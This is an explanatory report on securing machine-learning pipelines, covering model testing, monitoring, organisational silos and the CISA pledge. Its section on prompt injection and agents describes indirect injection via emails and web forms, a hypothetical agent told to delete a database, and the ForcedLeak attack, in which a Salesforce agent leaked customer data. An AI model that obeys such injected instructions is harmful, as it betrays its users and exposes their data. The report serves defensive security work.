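### Testing a running model

Software teams commonly check security with static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which sends inputs to a running application to see whether it misbehaves. The published notes for *EP224 Protecting the Learning Machines* don't include Kelley's answer on how far these methods apply to models.

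Static testing works as usual on the training code and libraries, and a model scanner extends it to the instructions inside a model file. Static testing can't analyze the weights, which are only numbers. Dynamic testing still works on the interface people use to reach the model. Testers can also attack the model itself, but the results are less conclusive with a language model.

Kelley said in *Your LLM Has No Idea What It's Doing*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Curiouser & Curiouser, that a language model's safeguards may block the same malicious prompt a thousand times and let it through on the next attempt. Even if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts could still succeed about 300 times.

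She contrasted this with cross-site scripting, a website flaw that lets attackers run code in other visitors' browsers, and said that proper testing and fixing can guarantee a site is free of it. That goes too far, since a test covers only the inputs someone tried. The difference is that a repaired website normally responds to the same input the same way every time. Many older kinds of model, including most fraud detectors, do too, so her warning applies mainly to language models.

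### Monitoring, prompt injection and agents

A model in service continuously receives inputs from users and other systems. Kelley recommends restricting who can use it, limiting the number of requests and watching for drift and misuse. In the TechNadu interview, she lists warning signs such as a burst of unfamiliar prompts or answers containing data they should not. An attacker who sends a few ordinary-looking inputs may produce none of these signs. A drop in accuracy can also take time to detect. A bank, for example, often learns of missed fraud only when customers complain.

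Kelley focused more on securing running AI systems during 2025. Malicious model files were the main example in her January column, but on 23 June Protect AI published her article on fast-growing threats to running systems. Since joining Noma, she has talked mostly about prompt injection and agents. Noma sells protection for running systems, so the change suits her employer, but it began before she left Protect AI.

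Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's data together, whereas conventional software keeps them apart. Both enter the model's context window, the text it processes at one time, along with the earlier conversation and any documents the software has retrieved. Kelley says this "flattens the trust boundary", because the model can't reliably distinguish its developer's instructions from those in a document. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email or web page that the model will read later, rather than prompting it directly.

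Kelley concludes that reliable controls belong in the software around a language model because building them inside it is "basically impossible". This is most important for agents, which can act on what they read. In her hypothetical example, an AI email manager receives a routine-looking message with a hidden instruction to delete the customer database. If its user has full access to the company's live systems, the agent could do it. Monitoring might record the deletion but could easily be too late to prevent it, whereas an agent without permission to delete the database can't carry out the instruction. The abstract of Kelley's 2026 talk on agentic AI advises against giving an agent credentials, payment data or production access that you wouldn't give an intern, unless you understand the risk.

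Kelley's best evidence for outside controls is ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma's researchers demonstrated. They hid instructions in a web form, and a Salesforce agent that read the form sent sensitive customer data to a website they controlled. The agent could do this because the site was still on a list of trusted addresses, even though Salesforce had let its registration of the domain lapse and a researcher had since registered it. Kelley said the injection would have worked anyway, but the theft depended on the outdated list.

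Her position is now close to that of Raff and colleagues, who also preferred changing the system around a model to hardening the model. It is harder to reconcile with her 2024 advice on adversarial training, at least for language models. Hardening may make injections less likely to succeed, but a company shouldn't rely on it to protect a database.

Companies also need to know which agents they have. Niv Braun, Noma's chief executive, says in TechNadu's *AI Observability* that monitoring should cover every prompt, response and tool call. Braun adds that most organisations can see little of what agents, including developers' coding agents, do on employees' own computers.

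### When the model is rented

Many organisations never handle a model file. They send requests to a provider's model over the internet, or buy software with a model built into it. The provider then controls many of the checks described above, as the table shows.

| Stage | What the provider controls | What the customer can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | File formats, model scanning, the model's libraries | The supplier's security assessments, and which products contain AI |
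| Training | The original training data, adversarial training | Any data the customer adds, including documents the model retrieves |
| Packaging and deployment | Signing and releasing the model | The customer's own application, and what the model has permission to do |
| Operation | The provider's filters and servers | Prompts, answers, actions and connections to other systems |

The checks on running systems are therefore the most useful to a customer, and Kelley's later work is more relevant here than her writing on model files. For example, a customer can test its own application by attacking it before launch, without seeing the weights. It should repeat the tests when the provider changes the model, because the old results apply only to the old version.

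At intake, a company mostly needs to know what it has bought. In CIO Influence's *Interview with Diana Kelley, Chief Information Security Officer (CISO) at Noma Security*, Kelley warns that suppliers don't always disclose that they have added generative AI to their products. She recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and reviewing every quarter which outside services connect to company data. A connection approved two years ago and since forgotten may still be able to read and change that data.

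## Bringing data scientists and security teams together

Many of these checks fail if data scientists and security teams rarely talk. In her SC Media column, Kelley writes that security, IT and ML teams work separately at many organisations, which can leave gaps in the pipeline. For example, a data scientist may download a model without knowing that the file can run code, and a security engineer who understands the risk may not hear about the download.

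Kelley discussed the same problem in 2023 on the We Hack Purple Podcast with host Tanya Janca, who had worked with her at Microsoft. According to Janca's notes, many CISOs seem to be pretending that data science is outside their remit, and both women thought these CISOs were wrong. Data scientists hold some of an organisation's most valuable data, so a CISO who ignores them may protect the company website more carefully than its customer records.

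### How notebooks escape review

In her notes, Janca also describes insecure Jupyter set-ups as widespread, though she concedes she may be generalising. A Jupyter notebook is a document in which users write code in short blocks, run each block and see the result underneath. It suits data scientists because they can change one step of an analysis without repeating the rest.

Programmers usually submit their code to a shared repository, where automatic scans and a colleague's review can catch mistakes. A notebook on a data scientist's laptop may never reach that repository. Scanning only the code would also miss sensitive data, because notebooks normally save results too. If a block of code displays ten customer records, those records stay in the file, and anyone who receives the notebook gets them. People also paste database passwords into notebooks to save time.

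Janca and Kelley discussed another gap, which arises when a language model supplies code from an existing library without naming the library correctly. If someone later finds a flaw in that library, the team gets no warning because its records don't show that the team uses it.

### Why moving checks earlier is different for data scientists

DevSecOps teams use "shifting left" to mean moving security checks earlier in development. In *Securing AI*, a February 2024 episode of The MLSecOps Podcast, Kaleb Walton and Gary Givental explained why this is harder with machine learning models. Kelley did not host the episode. Walton and Givental had worked together for years at IBM. Givental was still there, and Walton had recently joined the credit-scoring company FICO.

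Walton said the idea stays the same but the people at the early end of the lifecycle are different. Programmers in a mature software team already have security checks in their editing tools and when they submit code. The researchers he had worked with had no such checks and didn't know what the security staff were talking about. Martin Stanley of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who co-hosted, pointed out that security staff may not know what they are looking at either.

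The biggest practical difference between programmers' and data scientists' work is the data they need. A programmer can build and test a payment form with made-up customers, but a fraud detector trained on carelessly made-up payments will learn patterns that aren't real. Walton's team struggled to give researchers data that was both safe to share and useful. An early check on a programmer's work can therefore focus on the code, while a data scientist's work raises questions about data access before any code exists.

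Givental gave the example of data scientists in North America working with a European customer's data, where privacy law may restrict who can see what. He recommended a secure sandbox, a controlled environment where data scientists can use the data but can't take it out. A bank could put payment records in one, replace the names and card numbers, and let its data scientists run their notebooks there. But the trained model eventually has to leave the sandbox, and model inversion could then expose some of the data.

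Data scientists' tools need attention too. Givental mentioned newly discovered vulnerabilities in MLflow, a program for tracking experiments and model versions, and said they made every model that passed through it suspect. A security team that has never heard of MLflow is unlikely to make sure anyone updates it.

### Audit, controls and training

Kelley tells CISOs to start with an audit, then set controls, then keep training their staff. She gives each step only a sentence or so, without saying who should do the work or how to tell whether it has failed.

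A security engineer carries out the audit with data scientists, the IT staff who manage cloud accounts, and the staff who buy software. Together they list the models, datasets, notebooks and ML tools, record an owner for each, and rank the weaknesses they find. They should also compare each person's permissions across tools. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that someone with limited access to the data system may have much greater access to the release system, and could use it to manipulate deployed models. The audit has failed if the security team later learns about an old model from an incident or an unexpected cloud bill.

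Data engineers and privacy staff would write the rules for handling data, data scientists would write those for development, and the engineers who run the models would write those for deployment. A security engineer would be involved throughout. Together they would produce a short set of rules, enforced by software where possible, such as one that lets only scanned and signed models into production. A growing list of exceptions suggests that the rules don't fit the work, and it is a worse sign if data scientists copy records to their laptops to avoid the sandbox.

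Training should teach data scientists why a model file can run code, and security engineers how a team trains and tests a model. The aim can be modest. Robust Intelligence (2023) wrote that MLSecOps tries only to teach data scientists safer practices, not to turn them into security experts. The training should produce a record of what staff can do, perhaps from exercises in which they have to spot an unsafe file. It has failed if everyone completes the course but passwords keep turning up in notebooks. Protect AI offers a free course, MLSecOps Foundations, whose topics include how to "build an MLSecOps dream team".

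One weakness of Kelley's order, as Stanley's remark implies, is that untrained security staff could carry out an audit and miss much of what matters. The bank should teach its auditors the basics first, or at least put a data scientist on the audit team. Walton would also start with ordinary infrastructure security and add the ML controls later, which makes sense because a sandbox is of little use if anyone can log in to it.

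### Who does what at each stage

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) whitepaper of August 2025 is much more specific about roles. Evans and colleagues divide the lifecycle into nine stages, from planning to monitoring, and assign fictional workers to each. "Pang the Product Security Engineer" appears at all nine stages, an engineer who puts models into production at six, a data scientist at two and a data engineer at one.

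The whitepaper also matches each stage with threats from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation, and gives examples of what planners might forget, such as limits on queries. Kelley starts with an audit of existing systems, so her sequence is more useful to a company that already has dozens of models, while the whitepaper starts with planning and is a better guide for a new project.

The whitepaper lists data poisoning as a threat during continuous training, when new data triggers automatic retraining, but it assigns only the security engineer and the production engineer to that stage. Neither is the obvious person to notice that a batch of payments looks wrong. The whitepaper also presents the assignments as showing who is accountable, but it assigns at least two people to every stage without indicating which of them makes the decision.

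A company can fix this by naming one decision-maker for each step. In the hypothetical example below, a bank's data scientist wants to download a model that sorts customer complaints by topic.

| Step | Who decides | What that person produces | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of complaints | A page on the model's purpose and the data it will read | Nobody will take charge of the model after release |
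| Origin and licence | Data governance analyst | An AI-BOM entry | The licence forbids commercial use |
| File safety | Security engineer | A scan result and a record of a test on an isolated machine | The file contains unexplained code |
| Performance | A second data scientist | Test results on past complaints | The model often misses urgent complaints |
| Deployment set-up | Production engineer | A signed package, access limits and a way to restore the old system | The model can reach data it doesn't need |
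| Release | Head of complaints | A dated approval and a date for the next review | Any earlier step is incomplete |

Suppose the scanner flags the file. The data scientist is sure it's a false alarm and wants to start work. The decision belongs to the security engineer, who asks for a copy of the model in a format that can't run code. If no such copy exists, the head of complaints can ask the CISO for an exception but can't grant one. The CISO's answer goes on record with an expiry date so a temporary exception doesn't become permanent.

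The head of complaints makes the final decision because that department benefits from the model and will deal with the customers if it fails. The data scientist who asked for the model doesn't judge its performance, since someone who has spent weeks on a project may be too generous.

### The Secure by Design pledge

Companies that sell software also have to decide who is responsible for its security. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is a voluntary commitment for makers of business software, who promise a good-faith effort over one year towards seven goals:

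- greater use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in
- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of one or more common types
- easier installation of security patches
- a published policy that lets members of the public test products and report flaws without fear of legal action
- prompt and accurate public records of vulnerabilities
- better evidence, such as logs, for customers investigating an intrusion

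Under CISA's Secure by Design pledge, a company that makes measurable progress should publish how it did so. The pledge isn't legally binding, and CISA doesn't enforce it or check whether companies keep to it. According to CISA, it began with 68 companies. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267, including Protect AI.

On 7 February 2025, Protect AI published a post by Kelley about its decision to sign CISA's pledge. In March, she and her colleague Charlie McCarthy argued in Protect AI's *The Evolution of AI Security* (2025) that CISA's approach had worked for traditional software and should extend to AI. Under the principles behind the pledge, companies should take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about how they build and protect their systems, and have their leaders treat security as a business goal. They wrote that nobody should leave security solely to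 security teams, and that AI security staff need real authority over product spending and priorities.

None of the seven goals mentions models or training data, so signing commits Protect AI to good software practice but to very little that is specific to AI. The goals could still help its customers. For example, a bank can audit its ML tools more easily if they come with usable logs. The argument about authority is more relevant to silos, because a security engineer who can't delay a release has little reason to attend the meeting about it.

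### Do the checks slow research?

Givental, who supports MLSecOps, said that security controls create friction, make data scientists less efficient and frustrate them. For example, if a bank retrains 40 models every week and a security engineer spends two hours reviewing each new version, the reviews take 80 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. In a statement for CISA about a guide to AI security incidents, Kelley said she wanted organisations to secure AI "without stifling AI-driven innovation".

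Automation can save much of this time. On The MLSecOps Podcast, Nick James compared the pipeline to an assembly line and recommended placing reviews and model tests along it, so that they happen as part of the work. If software cleared nine of every ten new versions at the bank, the engineer's reviews would take eight hours a week. Automatic clearance would be reasonable for routine retraining, but a person should still look at a new data source or a model from outside.

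Some of the delay also comes from having no clear process. Givental described data scientists who can't get access to data because nobody knows who can approve it. A sandbox with a named person in charge might let them start sooner. They would still lose some freedom, particularly to install a new library the moment they want to try it.

### Does shared responsibility leave no owner?

The whitepaper describes security under DevSecOps as everyone's responsibility and recommends that ML developers, security staff and operations teams share it in the same way. The danger is that each group may assume another is handling a problem. Givental called this a "hot potato" and wanted someone to oversee access to data. His host, Daryan Dehghanpisheh of Protect AI, said companies had begun to appoint directors of AI security, with staff and funding.

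A director solves the problem of ownership but could create another of the silos that Kelley complains about. Protect AI's *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), also by Kelley and McCarthy, says that traditional organisations often have separate security workflows for ordinary software and ML. It recommends merging them for AI agents, which need both, and suggests mixed teams or clear handoffs and joint reviews. Walton's approach seems safer. He expected existing DevSecOps staff to take on MLSecOps, and wanted them to work closely enough with data scientists for each side to feel the other's "pain".

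### Does cooperation prevent incidents?

Kelley gives no figures in her column showing that companies whose teams cooperate have fewer incidents. In their announcement of the OpenSSF whitepaper, Evans and Andrey Shorov write that the gap between ML and security practice has created unprecedented vulnerabilities, but they don't give incident figures either. The whitepaper cites a 2024 survey for its claim that data scientists and AI engineers know much less about security than conventional programmers. This is a good reason to train them, but it doesn't show that training or joint reviews prevent attacks. Walton and Givental spoke from experience, mostly at one large company that ran its models in an environment it controlled.

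Comparing incident counts before and after a change would be misleading. CISA warns in its pledge that a company's published vulnerabilities may increase at first as its security improves. Similarly, a bank that starts examining notebooks could count more incidents because it will find exposed passwords it used to miss. It would learn more by tracking how long each exposed password remained usable and how many models reached customers without a review.
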